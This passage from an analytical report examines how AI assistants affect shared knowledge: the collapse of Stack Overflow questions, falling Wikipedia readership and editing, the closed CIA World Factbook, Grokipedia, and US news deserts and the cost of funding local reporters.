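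How far AI can replace human contributions depends on how a fact is established. A computer can check each step in the proof of a theorem from its axioms. But somebody has to observe and record a council's vote of four to three, because the result doesn't follow from anything already known.

| Claim | What can settle it | What AI can add |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem follows from its axioms | A proof | The proof and a check of every step |
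| A program produces the right output | A test | The program and the test |
| A protein has a certain shape | A laboratory measurement | A prediction based on earlier measurements |
| The council raised the parking fee | The minutes or a reporter who attended | A transcript, if somebody recorded the meeting |
| A factory polluted the river | Water samples and records from the factory | An analysis, once somebody has obtained them |
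| An official threatened an employee | A witness or a recording | A comparison of accounts, once people have given them |

AI can take over some of this work. An assistant can transcribe a council's video stream, email the clerk, or analyse hourly readings from a river sensor. But somebody has to install the sensor, and the council can decide not to stream an embarrassing meeting. A frightened witness may talk only to a reporter they trust. AI's discoveries therefore weaken the case for collapse much more in mathematics than in local news.

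### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

Contributions have fallen most dramatically on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Users asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They asked only 969 in September 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*. Meanwhile, Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025.

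AI isn't the only cause of the decline in Stack Overflow questions. Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the decline began long before 2022 and that a moderation strike disrupted the site in 2023. But the earlier trend explains only a small part of the later fall. Questions fell by about 15 percent a year between 2020 and 2022, according to the yearly totals in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). At that rate, users would have asked about 820,000 questions in 2025, but they asked 108,981, which was 92 percent fewer than in 2022.

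Smaller declines elsewhere are harder to attribute to AI. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice with 90 hobby communities, where AI is a poorer substitute for people. In the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities. The results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4 percent.

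Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as those in published studies, including one that estimated a 25 percent fall on Stack Overflow. These effects appeared because different communities had been growing or shrinking at different rates, which is a strong reason not to blame AI for every decline. Reddit's communities for idle curiosity, for example, had been shrinking by about 18 percent a year relative to the hobby groups. That would amount to 45 percent over three years, which is too small to explain what later happened on Stack Overflow.

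Easy questions on well-covered topics disappeared fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade the difficulty of Python programming questions. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the number of advanced questions fell even as their share grew. If the whole site had the same mix as the Python questions, users asked about 16,400 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of 86 percent.

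It is less clear whether AI drove experts away. Earlier research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) found that the decline was concentrated among newer users, but Amir's *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (2026) describes research that found experts leaving too. On a related site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, the highest-rated users' share of accepted answers fell from 53.5 percent in 2020 to 10.9 percent in 2022. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) notes that this was before AI assistants could have caused it. Questions there then fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025.

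According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a Stack Overflow executive replied that predictions of the site's demise mistake a change in how people access knowledge for the loss of that knowledge. The site still has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, but they go out of date as programming tools change. Programmers may also be working through the same problems in private chats or on company wikis, as Kallel and El Louadi note. In that case the knowledge survives, but outsiders can't read or correct it, which is nearly as bad for independent checking as losing it.

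Losing a public forum may also do relatively little harm in programming, because programmers can often test an assistant's code by running it. A resident can't check an assistant's account of a council decision that way.

### Signs that a collapse has begun

When contributions fall, the stock of shared knowledge may be collapsing or may be settling at a lower level. It should be possible to tell which once assistants stop improving and gaining users. If additions in the simple illustration fall from 10 to 5 and stay there, the stock loses 5 units in the first year, 4.5 in the second and less each year after that. In a collapse, additions would keep falling because the shrinking stock itself would discourage people from contributing. AI is still improving, so we can't yet tell from the Stack Overflow figures which is happening.

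If AI is causing people to contribute less to shared knowledge, contributions should fall most where AI is accurate and contributing is voluntary, and least where an employer or a licence requires people to keep learning. Kallel and El Louadi say that a uniform fall would be hard to reconcile with the theory. Researchers should count contributions across many public places to see whether people have moved from one to another, and should count people who have stopped separately from those who contribute less. If people used the time AI saved them to publish more difficult work, the model's central argument would fail.

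Kallel and El Louadi also expect AI advice to get worse after a collapse begins, as its human sources dwindle. Acemoglu's basic model doesn't include this decline because it holds the AI's accuracy fixed. An auditor can test for it by comparing errors about events from the past year with errors about older events. If errors rise only for recent events, and more of those events have no public record, the assistants are probably running short of new evidence. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, suggest watching for less varied human writing and for models that do worse on unfamiliar material. Their predictions come from a conceptual model that they haven't tested against real data.

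A town library can collect some of the most useful data itself. Each year it can pick 50 council decisions and count how many have a firsthand account by someone outside the council. If 40 had one last year and only 25 have one this year, residents are losing the means to check the council, even if every assistant reports the official minutes perfectly.

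## Keeping reference works maintained

A firsthand account of a council vote is of little use to people who don't know it exists. Encyclopedias, almanacs and other reference works lead people to such accounts by summarising and citing what others have published. The summaries need constant updating, because mayors lose elections and towns grow. Much of the world now relies on one reference work, Wikipedia, and on the volunteers who maintain it.

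### From many encyclopedias to one

Microsoft released Encarta on CD-ROM in 1993 and took buyers away from printed encyclopedias that cost far more. Wikipedia, which is free and which anyone can edit, launched in 2001. Microsoft closed Encarta in 2009, and in 2012 Encyclopaedia Britannica announced that it would end its printed edition after 244 years, though its editors still maintain an online one. Among national encyclopedias, Germany's Brockhaus went out of print, and Norway's *Store norske leksikon* survived only because nonprofit foundations took it over after its publisher gave up.

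Wikipedia gave readers far more coverage than Encarta, which had about 62,000 articles at its largest. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, puts Wikipedia's total at sixty million, in over 300 languages. Henner, who once chaired the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, also points out that coverage is uneven, with only 160,000 articles in Hindi, a language with 600 million speakers.

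The loss of accuracy was smaller than many people expected. In 2005 the journal *Nature* sent 42 pairs of science articles to experts, who found about four mistakes per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia's set of articles. Britannica disputed the method, and the comparison is too old and too narrow to show which is better now. Readers mainly lost a second opinion from a separate set of editors.

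Readers lost another source for checking answers on 4 February 2026, when the CIA closed its World Factbook. The agency began the Factbook in 1962 as a classified manual, later opened it to the public and put it online in 1997. It summarised 258 countries and territories, according to Information Today's *The U.S. Central Intelligence Agency unexpectedly discontinued its long-standing CIA World Factbook*. The CIA gave no reason for closing it, and its media office declined to comment to Michigan Public (2026). But its director, John Ratcliffe, had vowed to end programs that don't advance the agency's core missions, according to Associated Press' *CIA ends publication of its popular World Factbook reference tool* (2026). That is the most likely reason for the closure, though nobody has confirmed it.

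Willison (2026) reports in *Spotlighting The World Factbook as We Bid a Fond Farewell* that the CIA also took down the archive of past editions and redirected every page to the closure notice. Someone who follows an old citation for the population of Malta now finds that notice instead of the figure. The Factbook was always in the public domain, so anyone may republish an old edition, but keeping it up to date would take a staff.

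### How people catch mistakes in Wikipedia

Wikipedia's rules forbid editors from publishing their own findings. Editors must cite a reliable published source for anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. A Wikipedia article is therefore never a primary source, but readers can often follow its citations to one.

Suppose someone changes the population of the woman's town from 18,400 to 81,400. The change takes effect at once and appears in a public list of recent edits, which volunteers patrol for vandalism with the help of software, and it also shows up for anyone watching that article. One of these people opens the census page cited beside the figure, sees 18,400 and restores it. If the first person objects, the two can argue on the article's public talk page. The edit history keeps both versions, with the time and account name for each change, so readers can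 look up what the article said on a given day, which they can't do with an assistant's answers.

Many articles fall short of the citation rule. A volunteer group called WikiProject Medicine took five years to get the number of medical articles without references to zero, according to The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers. An article with one reference can still contain fifty unsupported sentences. Volunteers also have to notice when a cited source is no longer reliable. A coder known as ThinkingPark has built a tool that uses a language model to compare Wikipedia's citations with a database of retracted papers, The Signpost reports. Such a tool could catch a citation to the retracted article about bixonimania.

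People usually become editors by reading an article, noticing a mistake or a gap and clicking "edit", according to Henner. They become donors when they see a banner asking for money. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates in a draft plan that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion monthly readers, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors. That is about 5,100 donors and 180 editors for every million readers. The ratios are rough because the Foundation counts devices as readers and its figures come from different years.

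An 8 percent loss of readers also needn't mean 8 percent fewer editors, because someone who looked up a single date and left after ten seconds was never very likely to edit.

### How far readership has fallen

According to the Pew Research Center, the Foundation reported in October 2025 that people were viewing about 8 percent fewer pages than in the same months of 2024, and it attributed the decline to generative AI and AI search summaries. The Foundation saw the decline clearly only after it improved how it distinguishes people from bots.

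Longer comparisons have the same difficulty. Henner counts 194 billion page views across all Wikimedia projects in 2016 and 177 billion in 2025, a fall of 9 percent while the number of internet users rose by 83 percent. He suspects the true fall is larger, because some bots are still counted as people. But Movement Insights, the team that maintains the Foundation's statistics, explains that the 2016 figures also include automated traffic, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

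Villa (2026) gives more recent figures in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, based on a sample of 5,000 articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider vital. He compared views in the year to March 2026 with views in 2016–2019 and found that they fell by 26 percent across eight languages and by 15 percent in English. Views of articles on maths, physical sciences and technology fell by between 43 and 85 percent, while articles about people and places held up much better. Villa thinks AI is probably the biggest cause, but that social media, apps and Google's handling of search results also contributed.

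In English, well-maintained articles kept more of their readers. The tenth that editors had worked on most recently lost about 7 percent of their views, while the most neglected tenth lost 34 percent. In Japanese there was almost no gap. The English gap may exist because upkeep attracts readers, or because editors prefer to work on articles that people still read.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, April 2026 draft) concludes that Google's AI Overviews cut views of the English Wikipedia articles in its sample by about 15 percent. To isolate the effect, the researchers used the fact that Google introduced Overviews in the United States before other countries. Wikimedia's data don't show which country an article's readers are in, so the researchers used language as a stand-in. They compared 52,262 English articles with the same articles in Hindi,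 Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, for 146 days before Google began testing Overviews on 22 March 2024 and 146 days after. The second period ended the day before Google extended the feature to countries such as India and Japan.

That estimate is probably much too high. The draft's averages show that English articles lost 242 views a day each, and articles in the other languages lost about 21. The main method in effect subtracts the second number from the first and attributes the remaining 221 views, or 15 percent of the English average, to Overviews. But the English articles started with nearly ten times as many views, so anything that reduced reading everywhere, such as students leaving for the summer, would reduce their views by far more. English fell by 16.6 percent and the other languages by 13.5 percent. If Overviews had no effect and English had also fallen by 13.5 percent, the same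 subtraction would still have attributed a 12 percent drop to Overviews.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan prefer to count views because publishers' income depends on them, but they also report a model of proportional changes, which estimates the loss at 3.5 percent. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that a later version of their study finds a loss of about 5 percent in visits from search engines. The two results are consistent, because the draft cites industry estimates that search supplies 70 to 80 percent of Wikipedia's visits, and 5 percent of that is 3.5 to 4 percent of the total. Google disputes the referral measure.

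The April draft also found larger losses for culture (19.6 percent) and geography (16.6) than for history and society (9.9) or science, technology and maths (7.4). This makes sense, because a sentence can give an actor's age but will rarely explain a theorem. However, these percentages have the same problem as the 15 percent figure, so the ranking is only suggestive. It is also nearly the reverse of Villa's. Both could be right if students took their maths questions to chatbots, which a study of AI Overviews would mostly miss.

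### Whether fewer people are editing

Total editing has not fallen along with views. Henner reports that edits rose by 37 percent between 2016 and 2025, while new registrations fell by 36 percent, from 317,000 a month to 202,000. He concludes that a shrinking group is doing more of the work. That may be true, but his evidence is a doubling of edits per new user. This ratio divides everybody's edits by the number of newcomers, so it doesn't measure how hard the experienced editors are working.

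The number of new active editors on Wikimedia's projects fell by 20 percent between 2019 and 2024, then rose slightly in mid-2025, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate Contributor metrics growth in Wikidata (and Commons)* (2025). The encyclopedias don't seem to have shared in the rise. In August 2025, the projects had 849 more new active editors than a year earlier, but Wikidata, a database of facts, gained 938 and Commons, an image library, gained 334. The other projects, including all the Wikipedias, therefore had about 420 fewer in total.

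The number of experienced editors is holding up better than the number of newcomers. The Signpost (2026) reported that English Wikipedia reached a milestone in its number of highly active editors in June 2026. Experienced editors can keep articles in good shape for years after new editors stop arriving. Much of the fall in newcomers came before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused that part.

Volunteers may also stop for reasons unrelated to AI. *Community Tech development team disbanded* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 20 May 2026 the Foundation disbanded a team that built tools at editors' request, cutting the roles of five engineers and a manager. More than 1,000 editors signed a pledge of solidarity with the workers and their union, and many suggested a strike in which the most prolific editors would fix only the worst vandalism, according to Beutler Ink's *Editor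 strikes and Wikipedia might*. A labour dispute at an encyclopedia would be a nuisance if there were several large ones, but could leave much of the world's general reference material out of date if there were only one.

### Paying for the upkeep

Bots have added more to running costs than the loss of readers has saved. Crawlers and other bots produced over 88 billion page views in 2025, according to Pew. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* attributes 35 percent of page views to bots, but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. When many people read about a new pope, nearby servers can give most of them a stored copy of the page. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which the main data centre more often has to supply.

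According to *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026), the Foundation wants to move more commercial bots to Wikimedia Enterprise, a service that sells companies fast, well-formatted access. Because the articles are free to reuse, a company that can tolerate slower access has little reason to pay unless the Foundation limits that company's crawlers. The Foundation has also raised the monthly limit on one service in the free version from 5,000 requests to 50,000, according to Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026). This helps researchers and small developers, and probably loses few sales to large AI companies, which need far more requests. People use Wikipedia to check those companies' answers, but if Enterprise became a major source of income, Wikipedia would depend partly on their money.

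Better attribution in AI answers would cost the companies less. The Foundation has published a framework for crediting Wikipedia and, according to Datta, hopes that at least four companies will agree to feature its content prominently. But most people don't follow the links in AI answers. If better credit brought back 100,000 readers, Wikipedia would gain about 18 editors at the average rate. Attribution is more useful for judging whether answers are independent, since someone who sees two assistants name the same Wikipedia article knows to count them as one source.

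According to the Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan, nearly 90 percent of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come through Google, and the Foundation expects replacement visitors to be harder and more expensive to reach. It has already begun advertising in Times Square, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026). One of its targets is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10 percent by the end of December 2026, so it could meet the target and still lose a substantial number of views.

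### Finding editors and keeping other works alive

Schools and libraries can recruit editors who would never have found a reference work through a search engine. Wiki Education, a US nonprofit, helps university teachers assign Wikipedia articles as coursework. Its *Announcing the 2026–2027 Annual Plan* (2026) promises a simpler assignment, more workshops for teachers new to such coursework and a link to Canvas, software that universities use to run courses. The main weakness is that students may stop editing when the course ends. Funders should therefore ask how many are still editing a year later, as well as how many words they added.

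Libraries can contribute material too. *Wikimedian in Residence and Research Visibility Champion* (Harangozó, 2026) describes how the London School of Economics library did this. The number of Wikipedia articles using the library's images rose from 1,901 to 3,238, and monthly views of those articles rose from 1.92 million to 3.28 million. Views per article stayed at about 1,010, so the library reached more people by illustrating more articles, with no sign that the images drew extra readers to each one.

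Recruiting won't help if editors spend their time removing AI-written text. Since August 2025, English Wikipedia's administrators have been able to delete an article without the usual discussion if it has clear signs that nobody reviewed the AI's work, such as references that don't exist. This rule works against careless users, but someone who removes those signs can still get a plausible but wrong article past it. A total ban would be hard to enforce and would rule out useful help. Henner wrote his essay about Wikipedia's future with help from Claude, and The Signpost published it with a note warning readers who might find that offensive.

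Public money can keep a second encyclopedia going, especially in a language with too few speakers to support a commercial one. Norway and Denmark both help pay for online national encyclopedias in which experts write or review the articles. These can't match Wikipedia's coverage, but they offer a separate set of editors, which is more useful than another summary of Wikipedia's pages. The Factbook shows the danger of leaving such a work to a single government agency. Grants that last several years and go through an independent body are safer, and a free licence lets someone else take over if the money stops.

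Offline copies are the cheapest safeguard against losing access to a reference work. With a free program called Kiwix, a library can keep all of English Wikipedia on a pocket-sized drive and use it during an outage. Copies go out of date, so reference works still need editors. But old copies also show what a work used to contain, and a library that had saved the Factbook every January would still have the editions that the CIA took down. Web archives, whose problems are discussed later, save old copies on a much larger scale.

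### Grokipedia as a second source

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model. Many of its first articles were copied or adapted from Wikipedia and carried a notice saying so. Where Grokipedia copied Wikipedia, the two count as one source. When Grok writes an article from scratch, it still summarises records that people made.

The same is true of Wikipedia's editors, so Grokipedia could still add something if Grok rejected mistakes that the editors had missed. A researcher could measure this by collecting 200 errors that stood in Wikipedia when Grok wrote its articles and that editors have since corrected, along with 200 true statements from the same articles. If Grokipedia agreed with 95 percent of the true statements and 70 percent of the false ones, its agreement would multiply the odds that a claim is true by 0.95/0.7, or about 1.4. A claim that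 was 90 percent likely to be true would become 92 percent likely. (These percentages are invented, and a fair test would need to include errors that are hard to spot.)

Grokipedia's process for corrections is also weaker. Readers were soon able to suggest changes, but Grok decided whether to accept them, so the same model wrote the articles and reviewed corrections to them. xAI controls Grok, and a change to its instructions like the one that disrupted its replies in May 2025 could affect thousands of articles. Like a second assistant, Grokipedia is most useful when it contradicts the first source.

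### Signs that a reference work is failing

Unrepaired errors are the most direct sign that a reference work is poorly maintained. Once a year, a library can choose 100 statements that are likely to have changed, such as the names of mayors and the heads of companies, and check each against a primary source. It should report the mistakes and record how long each one goes unfixed. If the typical repair took three days last year and takes three weeks this year, maintenance has got worse, even if the number of mistakes is the same. Nobody should plant errors as a test, since readers may believe them.

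Dead citations are easy to undercount. A program that looks for missing pages would count all the old Factbook links as working, because each one still leads to a page. Someone has to open a random sample of about 100 cited links and record separately which pages have disappeared, which redirect somewhere useless, and which no longer support the claim they are cited for.

The best measure of new editors is how many people who started last year are still editing this year. The count should cover only the encyclopedia, so that growth in Wikidata can't hide a fall in encyclopedia editors. A library should also check who maintains the articles about its own area. If one retired teacher made 90% of last year's edits to them, the articles may be excellent now but abandoned within a year of her losing interest.

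The Factbook's reliance on one funder is obvious, but Wikipedia is also exposed to one company's decisions, despite its 7.7 million donors. Nearly all of Wikimedia's revenue comes from individual donations, according to Henner, and those depend on people visiting the site and seeing the banners. Most of those visitors have come through Google, so a change to Google's results page could reduce donations from millions of people at once. Money isn't short yet (Beutler Ink headed its item on Wikimedia's tax filings "Cozy coffers"), so this is a good time for the Foundation to work out how much of its budget it could still cover in a year without visitors from Google.

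## Keeping reporters in places that are losing them

Wikipedia's editors can cite only what has been published. For most county boards and town councils in the United States, that meant the work of a reporter on a small newspaper. If the paper closes and nobody from outside the council attends the next meeting, neither an encyclopedia nor an AI assistant can tell readers what happened there.

Attending meetings is also easier than the rest of a reporter's job, such as remembering that the board rejected the same contract last year, phoning the member who left before the vote, and asking for a document the clerk would rather not hand over. AI can free up time for this work. *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) found local journalists willing to use it for mundane tasks so they could do more in-depth research and spend more time with people. An hour saved on transcription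 may let a reporter cover a second meeting, but it doesn't help a county that has no reporter.

### One question in a county without a reporter

Alexander County lies at the southern tip of Illinois. After a wave of closures in 2026, it became one end of a 130-mile stretch of five counties with essentially no local journalism, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). Suppose a resident of Cairo, the county seat, asks an assistant whether the county board renewed its ambulance contract last week, and why two members voted against it. (The question is invented, but the news outlets in the table are real.)

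| What the assistant could draw on | What it might find | What would probably be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The board's agenda and minutes, if the county has posted them | The motion and the vote | The reasons for the two votes against |
| The *Southern Illinoisan*, a regional paper with three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined | A story, if the dispute was big enough | Routine meetings, since no reporter regularly gets to the county |
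| Southern Illinois Source, a nonprofit that launched in October 2026 with a $100,000 grant | A feature on ambulance services in the region | Last week's vote |
| Local Facebook groups | An account by somebody who was there | Any check on that account, and often access for crawlers |
| Old stories from papers that have closed | The history of the contract | Everything since the closure |

The assistant may be able to answer the first half of the question from the minutes. If they record only the vote, nothing in the table is likely to explain the two votes against. A good assistant would say so, but a worse one might offer a plausible reason, such as cost. Either way, the resident's only record of the meeting comes from the board.

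Residents of such places already rely heavily on each other for news. In a survey for Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, 42 percent of people in news deserts used social media news groups daily and 41 percent watched local TV news daily, according to beSpacific's *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media*. A neighbour who attended a board meeting is a good witness to it, but the board doesn't have to answer her questions, and she may not go next month.

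Assistants can also leave out local reporting that does exist. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared the news sources that assistants and search engines returned to users there. The assistants generally drew on a less varied set of outlets than the search engines did, and gave people searching in their own language less news from their own country. A local paper that is still publishing can therefore lose readers because an assistant uses a foreign outlet instead.

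### How many places have lost their reporters

Medill's Local News Initiative tracks news outlets in every US county and calls a county with no locally based news source a news desert. In October 2026 it counted 238 news deserts. That was 26 more than the year before, the largest one-year rise in at least five years.

| Medill's count | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Counties with no local news source | 212 | 238 |
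| Newspapers lost since the previous report | 148 | 170 |
| Newspapers remaining | 5,419 | about 5,400 |
| Start-ups over roughly five years | more than 300 | 287 |
| Fall in large newspapers' web traffic over four years | more than 45% | 50% |

The web introduction to the Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) gives the 2025 total as 213, but the full report (Metzger, 2025) gives 212. The new comparison evidently uses the full report's total, since 238 minus 26 is 212. One county probably changed category between the two versions, which doesn't affect the trend.

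Medill counted 170 newspaper closures in the 14 months from July 2025 to August 2026, or about 12 a month. If the 148 losses in the previous report cover a single year, the rate was the same. But the number of news deserts rose by 26 in this report and by only 6 in the previous one, so the main change may have been in where papers closed. A county with three papers can lose one without becoming a news desert. In June 2026 Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen small papers in Illinois, and some of those were probably the last in their county.

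The total number of newspapers hardly changed despite 170 losses, so Medill must have added titles to its database, either new ones or old ones it had missed. It also added commercial television for the first time, according to the Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). Adding television can only reduce the number of counties with no outlet, so it can't explain why that number rose.

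Medill identified 75 local news start-ups in the past year, fewer than half the number of papers lost, and start-ups rarely open where papers have closed. More than 90 percent of digital-only local news sites are in metropolitan counties, while almost 80 percent of news deserts were mainly rural in 2025. Metzger's team listed 249 counties that each had more than a 40 percent chance of losing their only local news source within ten years. If those odds are right, about 100 of these counties would become news deserts.

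Counting news deserts by county understates the shortage of local reporting. Massachusetts has no news-desert counties, but many of its 351 cities and towns, each with its own government, have no outlet, according to What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025). Besides the US counties with no local news source, another 1,525 had only one in 2025. Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) puts the national average at 7.8 local journalists per 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002. At that rate, a county of 10,000 people would have less than one full-time reporter.

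Local television is a weaker second source than the number of stations suggests. The ten largest owners control 75 percent of local TV newsrooms, according to the Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026). In Indianapolis, one company owns both the Fox and the CBS stations. If both broadcast the same report, they count as one source.

### What happens after a newspaper closes

Newspapers tend to close in places that are already losing people and businesses. Those places might have had costlier loans and fewer candidates for mayor anyway, so a study has to separate the effect of the closure from the decline that caused it.

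The best attempt to measure the financial effect of losing a newspaper uses the interest that local governments pay on bonds. In *Financing dies in darkness?*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) found that borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a closure, or about $650,000 per bond issue. Using bonds from 1999 to 2015, they compared counties that lost a paper with similar counties that didn't. In an earlier presentation, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2018) reported a larger effect on riskier bonds, which a government repays from a particular source of income such as tolls, and in counties that had few newspapers to begin with.

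Two other tests support their claim that the closures were the cause. Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* reports that neighbouring counties with similar economies and healthier newspapers had no such increase. The researchers also used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers at different times in different places. Its arrival could ruin a paper even where the local economy was doing well. This test works only if Craigslist had no other effect on public borrowing, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

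There is also evidence of how the closures raised costs. Government wages and deficits grew, and governments more often sold bonds through a bank they had chosen instead of taking bids. But the extra cost is smaller for small places. A rural county that borrows $10 million would pay an extra $5,000 to $11,000 a year, which wouldn't cover a reporter's salary. Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for public support for local journalism, is right that the national total is large, but few news deserts could save enough on borrowing to fund a newsroom.

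The evidence on corruption is less conclusive. Matherly and Greenwood (2023) compared changes in federal corruption charges in court districts that lost a major daily paper with changes in districts that didn't. Greenwood writes in the Columbia Journalism Review that they studied 65 closures between 1996 and 2018. Charges rose by roughly 7 percent after a closure. Charges depend on prosecutors' effort as well as officials' behaviour, and reporters often uncover the cases that prosecutors take up, so the true rise in corruption may have been larger. But a court district can contain millions of people, and the comparison can't rule out that some other local problem both closed the paper and encouraged corruption. The study also covers big dailies, while most of the papers closing now are small weeklies.

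The longest record of how newspapers affect voter turnout comes from the economists Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson, who studied the opening and closing of US dailies from 1869 to 2004. A county's first newspaper raised turnout by about 1 percentage point, and an additional newspaper raised it by about 0.3 points. They compared changes within counties around the time a newspaper opened or closed, which makes a county's slow decline a less likely explanation for the results. In presidential elections, however, the effect faded once people had radio and television. British government research also linked local newspaper circulation to turnout, according to Press Gazette, but people who vote may be more likely to buy a newspaper.

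Local politics can suffer when newspapers cut staff, even if they don't close. In California cities where this happened, fewer people ran for mayor and the races became less competitive, according to research cited in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026). The same review links newspaper closures to more party-line voting. The best-known study of this link, by Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway, matched counties that had lost a newspaper with similar counties that hadn't. It found 1.9 percent less split-ticket voting (choosing different parties for different offices) in the counties that had lost one. The effect is small, and matching can't account for unmeasured differences between counties. But the finding is consistent with other research cited in *Does Local News Stay Local?* (2025), in which more local coverage was associated with weaker feelings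 of political division.

### How much of the loss is due to AI

AI can account for very little of the decline in local news so far. Just over 150 counties had no local news source in 2005, and 206 had none by 2024, when AI answers had only begun to appear in ordinary search. By then, newspapers had lost more than three-quarters of their jobs.

The closures of the past year also had other causes. Newsprint prices rose by nearly 18 percent, print advertising kept falling, and some owners retired without finding a buyer. A rural weekly earns most of its money from print, so it would have closed for these reasons even if nobody had asked an assistant about the town.

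AI has probably hurt the larger papers' websites more, but it isn't the main reason their traffic has halved in four years. Suppose a paper gets 40 percent of its visits from Google. In the experiment on AI Overviews, people made about 15 percent fewer clicks across all their searches, so this paper would lose about 6 percent of its visits. If Google showed an Overview on every search that used to lead to the paper, the loss would be about 15 percent. The paper would also lose visits from people who now ask a chatbot instead of searching. The rest of the fall must have other causes. Metzger points to competition from social media creators. In a Chicago poll, nearly a third of people had received news from them.

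The danger is greater for whatever might replace the lost papers. A digital start-up depends on people finding its website and has no print edition to fall back on. Keierleber (2026), in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*, reports that executives at McClatchy, a 169-year-old newspaper chain, told staff in November 2026 that local journalism was no longer a viable business model. Some chains already publish a lot of AI-written text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) detected it in over 15 percent of articles at Boone News Media and CherryRoad Media, but in under 1 percent at Hearst. This may be harmless for a weather report, but a local paper's AI-written summary of council minutes gives readers nothing that isn't already in the minutes.

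### What two reporters per county would cost

Two reporters can cover for each other during holidays, and one can follow a story while the other covers meetings. At a salary of $50,000, plus 30 percent for payroll taxes, benefits and equipment, each would cost $65,000 a year.

238 counties × 2 reporters × $65,000 = $30.9 million

Hiring one editor for every ten reporters, at $90,000 per editor, would bring the total to about $35 million a year. Adding one reporter in each of the 1,525 counties with only one news source would cost another $99 million, not counting editors. These sums are modest for a national programme. According to Rebuild Local News, state and local policies were already due to provide $74 million for local news in 2026, though most of that money goes elsewhere.

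### Who could pay

| Method | Example | Evidence so far | Main risk of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credits for hiring | Canada has offered up to C$29,750 a year per journalist | Rewards employment, but also pays for reporters whom papers would have kept anyway | Low while a fixed formula sets the amount |
| Public-service reporters in local newsrooms | The BBC set aside up to £8 million a year for about 150 reporters in the UK | Easy to check, because their job is to cover councils | Whoever chooses the newsrooms can favour some |
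| Public broadcasting | Congress had allocated over $1 billion to US stations for two years | Signals reach 82 percent of news deserts, but few stations report from them | Politicians can cut the money, as Congress did in 2025 |
| Philanthropy | A $100,000 grant started Southern Illinois Source | Has launched many outlets, mostly in cities | Donors choose the places and subjects |
| Bargaining laws | Google agreed in 2023 to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year | Raised real money in Australia and Canada, though Meta blocked news in Canada | Publishers come to depend on gateways they should report on |
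| Levies on large gateways | Australia proposed a charge in 2024 that companies could reduce by paying publishers | Very little | Low if an independent body distributes the money |
| AI licence deals | News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth over $250 million in five years | Helps publishers with large archives and well-known names | The newsroom depends on a company whose answers it should check |

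The most important difference is whether the money can reach a county with no newsroom. Tax credits, bargaining payments and licence deals go to publishers that already exist. They may keep the last paper open in a one-paper county, which is cheaper than starting a new one, but they don't help Alexander County unless an outlet elsewhere expands there.

Illinois is a discouraging case for tax credits. It began a $5 million annual programme in 2025, worth $15,000 for most reporters, and still lost 30 newspapers in the 14 months to August 2026, twice as many as any other state. The credit may have saved other papers, but at that rate $5 million covers at most 333 reporters and only a fraction of their pay. It can keep a paper open when the owner is close to breaking even, but not when the owner wants to retire.

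AI licence deals are the funding source least suited to places that are losing reporters. News Corp's deal averages about $50 million a year, which is more than it would cost to employ two reporters in every news desert. AI companies pay for volume and reputation, and a weekly paper with 3,000 readers has little of either, even if it has the only independent account of a vote. Small publishers could license their work together and divide the income by how many reporters each employs, as Canada does with much of Google's money. Dividing it by number of articles would reward the chains that publish the most AI-written text.

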